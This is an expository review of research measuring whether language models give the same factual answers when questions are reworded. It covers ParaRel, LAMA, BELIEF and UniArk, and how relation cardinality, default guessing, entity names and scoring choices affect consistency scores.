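# How language models' factual consistency under rewording varies with relation type, entity popularity and entity names

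## What factual consistency means and how it is measured

Factual consistency is the tendency of a language model to give the same answer to a factual question however it is worded. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict missing or following words, and it picks up a good deal of information about the world in the process. The information it gives can depend on the phrasing of the question. Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, give the example of a model that contradicts itself about where the Scottish painter Anne Redpath died, completing "Anne Redpath passed away in" with Edinburgh and "Anne Redpath's life ended in" with London.

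Models' factual consistency under rewording varies greatly with the kind of fact (a birthplace, an owner, a neighbouring country), how well known the person or thing is, and which of its names the question uses. The usual summary is that models are consistent on famous entities and on questions with one right answer, and less consistent on the rest. Testing that summary requires defined terms and a measure of agreement, which researchers developed on models far smaller than today's.

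### Facts, templates and names

Researchers in this field write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, took this notation from databases and applied it to language models in a test called LAMA. For each relation they wrote a template, a sentence with a slot for the subject and a gap for the object, such as "[S] was born in ___". If the model completed "Dante was born in ___" with Florence, they counted it as knowing the fact. The largest part of the test used 41 relations from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia, with one template and up to a thousand facts per relation. They recognised that another template could give better or worse results, so they treated their scores as a lower bound on what a model knows.

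The subject slot takes a name, and most entities have several. The canonical name is the one a reference source treats as standard, usually the title of the Wikipedia article. Any other name for the same entity is an alias, such as an abbreviation, a birth name or a former name. A surface form is any string that names the entity, whether it is the canonical name or an alias. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the footballer Pelé, with "Pelé" as the canonical name and "Edson Arantes do Nascimento" as an alias.

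Popularity means how well known an entity is. Researchers estimate it from views of the entity's Wikipedia page, the number of links to that page, or how often the entity appears in a model's training text. These estimates usually apply to the entity as a whole rather than to each of its names, so they can be high even when a particular name is rare. Pelé, for example, is world-famous, but his full birth name is rare in print.

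### How many right answers a relation has

Cardinality describes how many objects a subject can have in a relation, and how many subjects an object can have. There are four kinds:

- **One-to-one (1-1):** a country and its capital. France has one capital, and Paris is the capital of one country.
- **Many-to-one (N-1):** place of birth. Dante has one birthplace, but Florence is the birthplace of a great many people.
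- **One-to-many (1-N):** a mother and her children. She may have several, and each has one mother.
- **Many-to-many (N-M):** shared borders. Greece borders Albania and Bulgaria, and each of those borders other countries too.

A question about the object has one right answer in both 1-1 and N-1 relations, so both count as single-answer relations. Most of the evidence about single-answer relations comes from N-1 relations, such as birthplace and manufacturer, and much less comes from 1-1 relations, such as capital. Petroni and colleagues class 2 of LAMA's 41 Wikidata relations as 1-1, 23 as N-1 and 16 as N-M. BEAR, a newer test, has no N-M relations. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) uses a version of BEAR with 60 relations, of which 46 are N-1 and 14 are 1-1.

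The labels are also not always reliable. Hagström and colleagues found that a supposedly single-answer relation listed both Sony and Nintendo as the producer of the SNES-CD, a cancelled games console. In the relation "official language", 280 of 900 entries were duplicates, and they concluded that it was not an N-1 relation.

### Consistency and correctness

*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) defines a model as consistent if its answers to two wordings of the same query do not contradict each other, and measures correctness separately. Its examples come from BERT-large, a 340-million-parameter model that Google released in 2018 and that works by filling gaps in sentences. When asked who made Yahoo! Messenger in three different wordings, BERT-large answered Microsoft each time, which was consistent but wrong. For three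 wordings of a query about the birthplace of Adriaan Pauw, a Dutch statesman, it answered Amsterdam, Madagascar and Luxembourg. Amsterdam is correct, so testing only the first wording would have made the model look better than it was.

The definition covers only relations with a single correct answer. If a model names Albania as a neighbour of Greece under one wording and Bulgaria under another, the answers don't contradict each other, because both border Greece. For relations with several correct answers, Elazar and colleagues make the same comparison but call the result determinism.

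### ParaRel

Elazar and colleagues built ParaRel, the test that most later work refers back to. It covers 38 of LAMA's 41 relations with 328 templates, from 2 to 20 per relation and 8.63 on average. They treat 31 of the relations as single-answer and 7 as N-M. Given the LAMA count, at least six of the single-answer relations were ones that Petroni and colleagues had classified as N-M, so some of the apparent inconsistency in those relations may be a model giving two correct answers.

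Elazar and colleagues built the templates in four steps. They started with LAMA's one template per relation, then added the correct paraphrases from LPAQA, an earlier collection that software had produced by mining text or by translating sentences into another language and back. Next, they used a tool that matches grammatical structure to search Wikipedia for sentences containing both the subject and the object of a known fact, and extracted more templates from these by hand. Finally, the annotators wrote others from their own knowledge of English. Two other experts then reviewed and corrected all the templates, and discarded any they could not agree on.

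Graduate students checked 156 pairs of supposed paraphrases and 61 control pairs with different meanings, and agreed with the intended label on 95.5% of the paraphrases and 98.3% of the controls. They took a second look at any pair where they had disagreed with the label, so agreement might have been somewhat lower after a single reading. The paraphrases are looser than strict logical equivalents. In a sample of 100, the most common change was replacing a word with a synonym, and "[X] expired at [Y]", which few people would write, counts as a paraphrase of "[X] died in [Y]".

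To test consistency, Elazar and colleagues put each subject into every template of its relation and recorded how the model filled the gap. They restricted the model's choices to objects that are correct for at least one subject in the relation's data. For birthplaces, this gives a list of places such as Paris, London and Tokyo. Without this restriction, a model may complete "originally aired on" with "tv", which is acceptable English but doesn't name a network.

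The restriction makes agreement easier, as Elazar and colleagues point out, so a model that scores poorly on ParaRel would score even worse if it could answer freely. The score also depends on the list. The list for continents has only five entries, so there are few ways to disagree. The list for birthplaces contains both Glasgow and Scotland. A city and its country do not contradict each other under the definition above, but the scoring compares strings and counts them as a disagreement.

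### The pairwise score

Paraphrase consistency compares the answers two at a time. A fact with n wordings has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of wordings, and its consistency is the share of those pairs in which the two answers match:

consistency = matching pairs ÷ [n(n − 1)/2]

Suppose a model answers four wordings of a question with A, A, B, A. Four wordings make six pairs. The answers match in the three pairs without the third wording and differ in the three with it, so consistency is 3/6, or 50%, although three of the four answers are the same. When all but one of n wordings get the same answer, consistency is (n − 2)/n, which is 0% with two wordings, 50% with four and 90% with twenty.

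Researchers compute a model's overall consistency score by averaging over the facts within each relation and then over the relations, so a relation with few facts counts as much as one with a thousand.

The consistency formula doesn't take correctness into account, so a model can score 100% even if most of its answers are wrong. For comparison, Elazar and colleagues include a baseline that always gives the relation's most common object, which has 100% consistency but only 23.1% accuracy. They therefore also report accuracy, the share of facts that the model gets right with the original LAMA template, and consistent accuracy, the share that it gets right under every wording. If A is the right answer in the example above, the fact adds nothing to consistent accuracy, because the model got it wrong under one wording.

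Unlike pairwise consistency, consistent accuracy falls as a test adds wordings. If a model has a 90% chance of being right on each wording, independently of the others, it will get both of two wordings right 81% of the time, but all of twenty only 12% of the time. It is therefore unsafe to compare consistent accuracy between tests that use different numbers of wordings.

### Agreement by chance

It helps to know how much agreement would arise if the model simply had preferences among answers and wording only shook the dice. Suppose that for some fact it gives the first possible answer with probability p₁, the second with probability p₂ and so on, and draws afresh for each wording. Two wordings both produce the first answer with probability p₁ × p₁, both produce the second with probability p₂ × p₂, and so on down the list. These outcomes exclude one another, so their probabilities add up:

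expected agreement = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

With a 90/10 split between two answers, the expected agreement is 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%. It falls to 50% with an even split and to 20% with five equally likely answers. An expected agreement of 61%, about the average for BERT-large, corresponds to a leading answer given 73% to 78% of the time.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, use one minus this sum as the probability that two wordings disagree. With only a few wordings, the sum slightly overstates the model's consistency because it also pairs each wording with itself. For the answers A, A, B, A, the observed shares are 0.75 and 0.25, whose squares add up to 0.625, while counting pairs gave 0.5.

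The formula also shows how consistent a model could be on ParaRel by guessing at random. A model could ignore the subject and guess each answer independently, in proportion to how common it is in the relation. The sum of squares can't exceed the largest share, and the most common object accounts for 23.1% of facts in the average relation, so this model would agree with itself at most 23.1% of the time on average. Real models score far higher, but a high score does not prove that a model knows the fact, because guesses need not be independent. For example, a baseline that always guesses the most common object is perfectly consistent.

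### Average scores since 2021

In 2023 Hagström and colleagues repeated the test with a cleaned version of ParaRel. They removed every fact whose subject appeared more than once in the same relation and dropped the "official language" relation, which left 30 relations and 21,830 facts. They tested BERT-large again, along with LLaMA, a model family Meta released that year, and Atlas, a much smaller model that looks up Wikipedia passages before it answers. Figures below are percentages, and ± marks the standard deviation across relations.

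| Model | Version of the test | Consistency | Accuracy | Consistent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest object every time | ParaRel, 2021 | 100 | 23.1 | 23.1 |
| BERT-large | ParaRel, 2021 | 61.1 ± 23.0 | 48.1 | 29.5 |
| BERT-large | cleaned, 2023 | 60 ± 23 | 48 | 29 |
| LLaMA-7B | cleaned, 2023 | 67 ± 18 | 67 | 36 |
| LLaMA-65B | cleaned, 2023 | 71 ± 16 | 75 | 43 |
| Atlas-large | cleaned, 2023 | 77 ± 14 | 81 | 47 |

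The cleaning barely changed BERT-large's scores, so the rise from 60% to 71% reflects the difference between the models, not the change of test. That rise is modest for a model nearly two hundred times the size. Accuracy rose much more, from 48% to 75%. Dividing consistent accuracy by accuracy gives the share of facts a model gets right with the original template that it also gets right under every rewording. This share is about 60% for BERT-large and 57% for LLaMA-65B, so by this measure the larger model's knowledge was no more robust to rewording.

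No comparable score appears to exist for the models of 2025 and 2026. Researchers still test rewordings, but they measure other things. Kissling and colleagues come closest in design, with five templates per relation, fixed lists of candidate answers and models of up to 12 billion parameters, including Alibaba's Qwen3.5. However, they treat agreement among the templates as a sign of the model's confidence and measure how well it predicts a correct answer, not the average over pairs.

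Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on reworded questions from four collections, two of factual questions (SimpleQA and TruthfulQA) and two of mathematical problems. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in 2025, answered 38.3% of the SimpleQA questions correctly in the original wording and 25.0% in every wording. The second figure is equivalent to consistent accuracy, so the gap that ParaRel found in BERT also appears in this newer model. Their agreement figures compare labels (correct, incorrect, not attempted) rather than answers, so two different wrong answers count as a match. Labels drawn at random from GPT-4.1's overall mix of 38% correct, 50% incorrect and 12% not attempted would already agree 41% of the time. GPT-4.1's agreement of about 86% between two wordings may therefore overstate its advantage over LLaMA-65B, which scored 71%.

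Other recent measures are less similar. Nishida and colleagues change the subject's name and keep the rest of the question fixed, and they too count two wrong answers as consistent. *RoParQ* (2025) uses multiple-choice questions and a logarithmic score based on how much accuracy varies between paraphrases. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) finds that most models change some answers when benchmark questions are reworded, and that the more consistent models often have low accuracy, like the baseline that gives only one answer.

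*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), by contrast, found that the correctness of answers from models including Gemma-2 and GPT-4.1-mini changed little across 12 prompt templates when human annotators judged the answers. Consistency in correctness is a more forgiving standard than giving the same answer, but the result suggests that crude automatic marking can create some of the instability that studies report.

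The ± figures in the table show how far single relations lie from the mean, not margins of error. For models without retrieval, the distance is typically about 20 points. BERT-large averaged 61%, but reached 92% on "capital of" and 44% on "owned by". LLaMA-65B had a smaller spread of 16 points, which is still more than the 11-point difference between its average and BERT-large's, so the choice of relation can matter more than the choice between a model from 2018 and one from 2023.

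## Relations with several correct answers

Part of the difference between relations comes from questions with more than one right answer. Elazar and colleagues tested BERT-large on three wordings of a question about which country borders Albania, and it predicted Greece, Turkey and Kosovo. The data listed a fourth country, Serbia, which borders Albania only if Kosovo counts as part of Serbia. Exact-match scoring would therefore count three errors and three disagreements between pairs of answers, although only Turkey is wrong.

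Even the wrong answer doesn't contradict the others. A person can't have been born in both Amsterdam and Luxembourg, so a model that gives both answers must be wrong at least once, which is clear without looking up the birthplace. But Albania could border both Greece and Turkey, so it takes a map to know that it doesn't border Turkey. To contradict itself, a model would have to affirm a border with Turkey in one wording and deny it in another.

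### Determinism in ParaRel

Elazar and colleagues therefore report consistency only for ParaRel's 31 single-answer relations, and determinism for the other seven. They describe determinism as a requirement taken from databases, which should return multiple results in the same order each time. Their test compares only the model's first answers, so it doesn't check the full order.

BERT-large scored 52.9% for determinism and 61.1% for consistency. RoBERTa-base, a smaller model from Facebook's 2019 reworking of BERT, scored 44.6% and 52.1%. Elazar and colleagues warn that the two kinds of score are not comparable, because they come from different relations. The lists of candidate answers also differ.

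These figures give little support to the claim that consistency collapses on many-to-many (N-M) relations. The gap is about eight points for each model, while BERT-large's scores on the 31 single-answer relations have a standard deviation of 23 points. If the seven N-M relations vary as much, random groups of 31 and 7 relations from one pool would differ by eight points or more about 40% of the time. Some single-answer relations, such as "owned by" at 44%, also score below the N-M average. An unknown share of the disagreements on N-M relations are pairs of correct answers, such as Greece and Kosovo.

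### Why a low score can be harmless

Suppose a relation has three correct answers for some subject, and a model gives them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, choosing afresh for each wording. By the sum-of-squares formula, two wordings receive the same answer with probability

0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 38%

The model disagrees with itself 62% of the time and is never wrong.

Now suppose that the third answer is false, as if the three were Greece, Kosovo and Turkey. The determinism score is still 38%, but the model is wrong one time in five. The pairs of answers now divide as follows:

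- **Same answer:** 38%, including 4% in which both answers are Turkey.
- **Different answers, both correct:** 2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 30%.
- **Different answers, one of them Turkey:** 2 × (0.5 + 0.3) × 0.2 = 32%.

Determinism puts the last two groups together, although only the last contains an error.

### Scores that allow for several answers

A fairer test needs the full set of correct answers for each subject. It can then check whether each answer is in that set, and whether the answers to all wordings of the prompt for a subject are in it. The second check is the counterpart of consistent accuracy. The table shows several scores for BERT-large's answers about Albania.

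| Score | What it counts | Greece, Turkey, Kosovo |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against one listed object | answers that match Serbia | 0 of 3 |
| Determinism | pairs with identical answers | 0 of 3 |
| Membership | answers in the correct set | 2 of 3 |
| Joint membership | pairs with both answers in the set | 1 of 3 |
| Full membership | subjects with every answer in the set | 0 of 1 |

Membership scores measure correctness but not stability. A model passes even if it names a different neighbour each time, which is acceptable in a quiz but can cause problems for a program that expects the same output from the same query. The test is also easy when many answers are correct. A model that can name only Shanghai will pass on "Name a city in China".

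Comparing ranked lists measures stability more fully than comparing first answers. Suppose one wording produces Greece, Kosovo, Montenegro and another produces Kosovo, Greece, Montenegro. The first answers differ, so determinism for this pair of wordings is zero, but both lists contain the same three countries, and two of the three pairs of countries are in the same order. Scoring shared members and order separately would distinguish a model that reorders the same answers from one that gives different answers under each wording.

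A third approach is to ask yes-or-no questions. "Does Albania border Turkey?" has one right answer, so the ordinary consistency score applies, and different answers to rewordings of the question contradict each other. The drawback is that this approach takes many questions, since each possible neighbour needs its own set of wordings.

### Accuracy by cardinality in LAMA

The idea that models do better on relations with one right answer goes back at least to the original LAMA test, whose 2019 results Petroni and colleagues broke down by cardinality. Each figure is the percentage of facts for which the model ranked the expected object first in a shared vocabulary of about 21,000 words, averaged over relations.

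| Type of relation | Relations | Facts | Commonest object every time | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-1 | 2 | 937 | 1.78 | 74.5 |
| N-1 | 23 | 20,006 | 23.85 | 34.2 |
| N-M | 16 | 13,096 | 21.95 | 24.3 |

Scores fall by 40 points from 1-1 to N-1 relations and by another 10 from N-1 to N-M. The number of right answers can't explain the larger drop, because 1-1 and N-1 questions both have a single right answer. On N-M relations, BERT-large did barely better than a baseline that always gives the relation's most common object.

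The figure for 1-1 relations is based on only two relations, which cover under 3% of the facts. Petroni and colleagues give "capital of" as their example of a 1-1 relation, and *BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024) gives "has capital", so the two relations appear to be the same kind of fact asked in both directions. BERT-large's score of 74.5% shows that it knew many capitals, but a similar score may not hold for other 1-1 relations.

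To allow for several correct answers, Petroni and colleagues removed any other object that their data listed as correct before checking where the expected object ranked. If the data gave both Greece and Kosovo as neighbours of Albania, ranking Greece first didn't count against the model when the expected answer was Kosovo. This works only for answers in the data. In one of their printed examples, the model had to name a country with which Kenya maintains diplomatic relations. The expected answer was Uganda, and BERT-large ranked India just ahead of it. Kenya has relations with both, so if the data omitted India, the test counted a correct answer as an error.

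These results also measure accuracy with one template per relation, so they do not show whether BERT-large would have changed its answers under another wording.

### Single-answer relations with several answers

Some relations that ParaRel treats as having a single answer can have several. The SNES-CD, for example, had two producers, Sony and Nintendo. A model that named Sony under one wording and Nintendo under another would be right both times, but ParaRel would count the answers as inconsistent.

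Hagström and colleagues searched the 23,097 entries for these relations and found 647 in which the same subject appeared more than once. Only 15 were exact repeats. One was "Audi R8, produced by Audi", which appears twice because a racing prototype and a sports car share the name. Nearly all the rest listed different objects for the same subject. The duplicates were very unevenly spread:

| Relation | Entries | Duplicates | Share |
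|---|---|---|---|
| official language | 900 | 280 | 31% |
| location (Wikidata's P276) | 764 | 74 | 10% |
| specializes in | 571 | 52 | 9% |
| part of | 746 | 64 | 9% |
| named after | 461 | 23 | 5% |
| produced by | 925 | 19 | 2% |
| born in | 779 | 0 | 0% |
| profession | 821 | 0 | 0% |

The cleaned version, ParaRel\*, leaves out "official language" and the 367 duplicates in the other relations. Together these made up only about 5% of the entries, which helps explain why BERT-large's average hardly changed.

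This method finds a second answer only if the data contain it. The profession relation has no duplicates, yet Hagström and colleagues note that one person can be both a diplomat and a politician. Citizenship has none in 958 entries, although many people are citizens of two countries. In such relations, the data list only one correct object, so ParaRel\* still treats some pairs of correct answers as contradictions. Birthplace is different because a person has only one.

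### MyriadLAMA and the BELIEF measures

Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*, added missing answers instead of deleting duplicates. They built their dataset, MyriadLAMA, from LAMA-UHN, a version of LAMA that leaves out facts that are easy to guess from the subject's name, such as that Apple makes the Apple Watch. For example, if LAMA-UHN listed only the guitar as an instrument that John Lennon could play, they would add the piano.

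The extra answers came from T-REx, the collection of Wikidata facts matched to Wikipedia text from which LAMA was drawn. They were missing from LAMA-UHN because it kept only the facts found by the most accurate of T-REx's three matching methods, according to an earlier version of the paper, *What Matters in Learning Facts in Language Models?* (2024). The three methods had accuracies of 98%, 96% and 88%. Zhao and colleagues used all three, which raised the number of facts from 27,106 to 34,048 for the same 24,643 combinations of subject and relation, or from an average of 1.10 correct objects per combination to 1.38. The sets of answers are still incomplete, partly because every object has to be a single item in BERT's vocabulary. For example, Costa Rica can't appear among the neighbours of Panama because its name is two words.

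MyriadLAMA also has far more wordings than ParaRel, with 100 templates per relation. Zhao and colleagues wrote five by hand and used GPT-4 to paraphrase each one 19 times, and human reviewers then filtered the results. Some templates only loosely match their relation. One template for place of death is "[X] spent the last years of life in [Y]", but someone could spend their last years in Paris and die on a trip to Rome.

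The accompanying set of measures, BELIEF, has three parts:

- **Accuracy and its fluctuation.** BELIEF picks one wording at random for each combination of subject and relation, computes the accuracy, and repeats this 50,000 times. It reports the average, the range and the standard deviation.
- **Consistency.** This is ParaRel's pairwise score, averaged over facts instead of relations.
- **Overconfidence.** This is the model's confidence in its answers minus its accuracy. For models that write free text, confidence is the share of 100 sampled answers that match the model's main answer.

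The accuracy measure counts an answer as correct if it matches any correct object, a rule that an early draft, *BELIEF*, makes explicit. The consistency measure has no such rule, so if a model answers "guitar" once and "piano" once, the pair is inconsistent even though both answers are correct. The overconfidence measure has a similar problem. The model with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would have 50% confidence in its main answer and 100% accuracy, so it would be classed as severely underconfident under *BELIEF*.

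This mismatch affects the published scores. Zhao and colleagues tested Llama3-70B, which Meta released in 2024, with five handwritten templates and four worked examples in the prompt, and measured an accuracy of 82% and a consistency of 46%. Those two figures would be impossible if every fact had one correct answer with one accepted name, because any two correct answers would then match. An accuracy of 82% means an average of 4.1 correct answers out of five. The share of pairs in which both answers are correct is lowest when the model answers four of the five prompts correctly for 90% of facts, which gives 6 correct pairs out of 10, and all five for the other 10%, which gives 10 out of 10. Both answers are then correct in 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 100% = 64% of pairs. Only 46% of pairs matched, so in at least 18% of all pairs, BELIEF accepted both answers as correct but counted them as different.

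The answers in those pairs may name different correct objects, use different names for one object (UK and Britain), or include different extra words. The scores don't separate these three cases. The results for the smaller Llama3-8B show that extra words matter in some settings. All figures are percentages.

| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy | Consistency | One-word answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 34.3 | 2.4 | 15.7 |
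| four, from any relation | 52.1 | 21.6 | 81.5 |
| four, from the same relation | 68.7 | 36.6 | 90.7 |
| four, same relation and template | 72.7 | 40.2 | 91.9 |

When Llama3-8B was given no examples, its accuracy was 34%, which implies that both answers were correct in at least 11% of pairs, yet only 2.4% of pairs matched. The model usually wrote more than one word in this setting, and BELIEF counts two answers as matching only if one contains all of the other. Much of the apparent inconsistency therefore came from differences in phrasing. This is a reason not to compare BELIEF's consistency scores with ParaRel's, which come from fixed lists of answers.

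### How models produce several answers

Research on how language models work internally helps explain why a model might give Greece under one wording and Kosovo under another. Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, studied how Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct list several answers to one question. The questions asked for cities in a country, songs by an artist or films with an actor. A typical prompt was "List three cities from China:". Yan and Jia analysed only the cases in which all three answers were right. The number of these cases ranged from 116 for Mistral on the country questions to 1,285 for Llama on the actor questions.

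Both models process text in 32 successive layers, and each layer has two main parts. Attention brings information from earlier words to the current position. The other part, known as an MLP, transforms the information at each position separately. Yan and Jia converted the output of each part into scores for possible next words, which showed what it was promoting or suppressing at that stage. The process has four steps:

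1. In the middle layers, attention carries the subject, such as China, to the position where the next answer will appear.
2. From the middle layers onwards, the MLPs raise the scores of all three answers together. They do so even for answers already in the list.
3. From about layer 28, attention lowers the scores of the answers already given, and the MLPs strengthen this effect.
4. In the last layers, both parts raise the scores of the answers again, especially those not yet given.

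After writing "Beijing", the model repeats the same steps. The scores for Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou all rise, then Beijing's score falls, leaving Shanghai with the highest score.

To check that the subject and the earlier answers drive the process, Yan and Jia first added noise to the model's internal representation of the subject. They then restored the undisturbed output of selected parts of the model and measured how far the probability of the next answer recovered. At the most important points, the probability rose by about 0.55. Adding noise to the earlier answers instead gave a similar result.

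In a second experiment, they blocked attention from the current position to chosen words and compared the MLPs' output before and after. The MLPs promoted the answers less when they had no access to the subject. Without access to the earlier answers, the MLPs suppressed those answers less, as expected, but also promoted new ones less. So having "Beijing" in the list helps the model find "Shanghai" and also stops it from repeating "Beijing".

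### How wording could change the first answer

A question such as "Albania borders ___" needs only one answer, so it involves only the start of this process, when there are no earlier answers to suppress. If the model promotes several neighbours at once, as it does with cities, it answers with the highest-scoring one, and a small change in the scores can change the answer.

How much a rewording must shift the probabilities to change the model's top answer depends on how close they are. For the question about Kenya's diplomatic relations, the figures from Petroni and colleagues convert to probabilities of about 5% for India, 4% for Uganda and 3% each for Tanzania, China and Pakistan. A rewording that raised Uganda's probability relative to India's by a little more than a fifth would reverse the first two. For the place where the composer Adolphe Adam died, BERT-large gave Paris 61% and London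 3%, so London's probability relative to Paris's would have to rise twentyfold. These are two examples from an old model, but they show why rewording can change the top answer more easily when several answers are equally good than when there is a single clear one.

Wording alone can shift a model's predictions by more than this. Zhao and colleagues replaced the subject with meaningless text, such as "N/A" or a question mark, to see which objects a template makes more probable when there is no real subject. For the relation "instance of", the average probability of "science" was 8.3% across all templates, but 52.8% with the template "[Y] contains [X] as one of its elements".

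Together these findings suggest that a model could recall the same correct answers under two wordings but list a different one first. The first answer could then affect the rest of the list, since earlier answers help to bring up later ones. This is an inference, because Yan and Jia used a single prompt template for each model and set of questions, which they name as a limitation. Their results therefore don't show whether a model promotes the same answers when the wording changes. Some wordings may also bring up a wrong answer instead of reordering the right ones, as BERT-large's answer of Turkey suggests.

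Asking for a list in several wordings would help to separate these possibilities. If wording only changes the order, the lists should share most of their members even when their first answers differ. A test that compared only first answers would also count two lists as agreeing perfectly when they differ further down. Yan and Jia print an example from their two models, which both listed Meryl Streep films. Llama gave *The Devil Wears Prada*, *The Iron Lady* and *Sophie's Choice*, and Mistral gave *The Devil Wears Prada*, *Sophie's Choice* and *Kramer vs. Kramer*.

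## Why consistency differs among relations with one correct answer

Consistency varies widely among relations with one correct answer. When Elazar and colleagues tested BERT-large in 2021, its answers matched for 92% of pairs of wordings in "capital of" but only 44% in "owned by". The simplest explanation is that BERT-large knew more about capitals than about owners. But a model can also score high by making the same default guess each time, or low because the test's wordings are odd or its list of answers contains near-duplicates.

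### Default answers and chance agreement

The baseline that always gives a relation's commonest object is an extreme case, and weaker habits also produce agreement. Suppose a model ignores the subject of a birthplace question and answers Paris with probability 0.7, London with 0.2 and Rome with 0.1, choosing afresh for each wording. Two wordings then receive the same answer with probability

0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 54%

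This is ten points more than BERT-large scored on "owned by".

A chance-corrected score allows for this. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, use the formula

corrected score = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

which gives 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement. They studied whether ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, judge their own outputs by the standard they used to produce them, and they needed the correction because their tests offered different numbers of options. For a choice among K options, they set chance agreement at 1/K.

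That setting wouldn't work on ParaRel, because a model that answered "Europe" to every question about continents, with five options, would get (1 − 0.2) ÷ 0.8 = 100%. A better chance level is how often two answers would agree if both were drawn at random from all the model's answers in the relation, whatever the subject. For the model that always answers "Europe", chance agreement is then 100% and the formula gives no score (zero divided by zero), which is reasonable because its answers carry no information about the subjects.

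The correction can reverse the order of two relations, as in this invented example:

| Relation | Model's answers across all subjects | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | three answers, with shares of 70%, 20% and 10% | 75% | 54% | 46% |
| B | ten answers, with equal shares | 65% | 10% | 61% |

Capitals remain more consistent than owners after correcting for chance agreement. In LAMA's two 1-1 relations, which concern capitals, the most common object is right for under 2% of facts. BERT-large got 74.5% right, which it couldn't have done by repeating a few answers, so chance agreement must be low and the correction would barely change the 92% consistency for capitals. The correction could only reduce the 44% for "owned by". If chance agreement were 23%, the share of the most common object in an average ParaRel relation, the 44% would fall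 to 27%. Default guessing therefore makes the gap between these two relations look smaller than it is.

### How templates shape guesses

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, measured how much BERT-large relies on default answers. They built a second dataset, WIKI-UNI, which has the same 41 relations as LAMA but in which each of a relation's objects is the correct answer equally often. The five most common objects in a relation cover 48% of LAMA's facts on average, but only 8% of WIKI-UNI's. Yet the five objects BERT-large predicted most often made up 58% of its answers on LAMA and still made up 52% on WIKI-UNI. Its accuracy fell from 30.4% on LAMA to 16.5% on WIKI-UNI. Reliance on default answers may not explain all of that drop, because WIKI-UNI also gives more weight to rare objects, which BERT-large may have learned less about.

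Cao and colleagues then hid the subject, leaving only the words "was born in" with a gap on either side. In more than half of the relations, the probabilities the model gave to possible answers correlated above 0.6 with the answers it gave when the subjects were included. Cao and colleagues call this "guided guessing", meaning that the template suggests a set of likely answers and the subject moderately influences the choice among them.

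Guessing the object that a template favours raises consistency if all of a relation's templates favour the same object, and lowers it if they favour different ones. Templates for one relation can differ a good deal. For place of work, BERT-large got 11% of LAMA's facts right with "[X] used to work in [Y]" and 40% with "[X] was born in [Y]", which has a different meaning but favours objects that are often correct in the data.

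A model that answers freely can still be right by luck. If it guesses London more often than other cities, it will be right about many people who were born there. Faghih and colleagues argue that a correct free answer is very unlikely to be luck, because even a model that limits its guesses to cities has thousands to choose from, but this holds only if the guesses are spread evenly.

Training can also produce consistency without knowledge. Elazar and colleagues trained BERT-base further to give similar answer probabilities for paraphrases, using three relations for training and 25 others for testing. When they combined this training with BERT's ordinary gap-filling training, consistency rose from 58.2% to 64.0% and accuracy from 45.6% to 47.4%. Without the ordinary training, consistency reached 80.8%, but accuracy fell to 16.9%, lower than the 24.4% from always giving the most common object.

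Yang, He and colleagues (2024), in *UniArk*, tried to remove the defaults instead. They added small trainable layers to BERT-large and left its original parameters unchanged. A penalty encourages the model to give equal probabilities to the leading candidates when the subject is hidden. The model also combines its predictions for the plain sentence with those for the same sentence after "It is true that" and "It is false that". All figures below are percentages.

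| Version of BERT-large | Correct answers with the subject hidden | Consistency on ParaRel |
|---|---|---|
| no extra training | 4.2 | 46.6 |
| added layers, ordinary training | 12.8 | 65.2 |
| penalty only | 0.0 | 66.3 |
| prefixes only | 13.2 | 70.5 |
| both (UniArk) | 0.04 | 71.3 |

The penalty almost eliminated correct guesses but raised consistency by only about one point, with or without the prefixes. Most of UniArk's gain over ordinary training came from the prefixes. So in this model, defaults had little effect on average consistency, although they may have raised it in some relations and lowered it in others. Some of the gain was unrelated to facts. For example, the model answered "It" in 7.4% of its predictions about official languages after ordinary training, but in only 1.2% with UniArk.

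### Names, answer lists and awkward wording

Hagström and colleagues identified four features of ParaRel that could affect consistency and compared scores with and without each one. The table gives their results for BERT-large and LLaMA-65B as percentages.

| Feature | Relations compared | BERT-large with | BERT-large without | LLaMA-65B with | LLaMA-65B without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| answer overlaps with the subject's name | 9 | 81 | 55 | 86 | 76 |
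| answer options overlap in meaning | 12 with, 18 without | 51 | 67 | 67 | 74 |
| object awkward in the sentence | 3 | 45 | 59 | 43 | 68 |
| one template of the pair awkward | 6 | 48 | 72 | 62 | 77 |
| both templates awkward | 6 | 32 | 72 | 39 | 77 |

When a subject's name contains the answer, as in "Nokia N9" for a phone made by Nokia, a model can answer by copying part of the question. Such names raised consistency by 26 points for BERT-large and 10 for LLaMA-65B. The effect on a whole relation depends on how many of its facts have such names. If 60% of one relation's facts and 20% of another's have them, the relations' consistency would differ by about 10 points for BERT-large (0.4 × 26) and 4 for LLaMA-65B, even if the model were otherwise equally good at both. But models don't always copy the name. For the maker of the Nissan Livina Geniss, BERT-large answered Nissan under one wording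 and Renault under two others.

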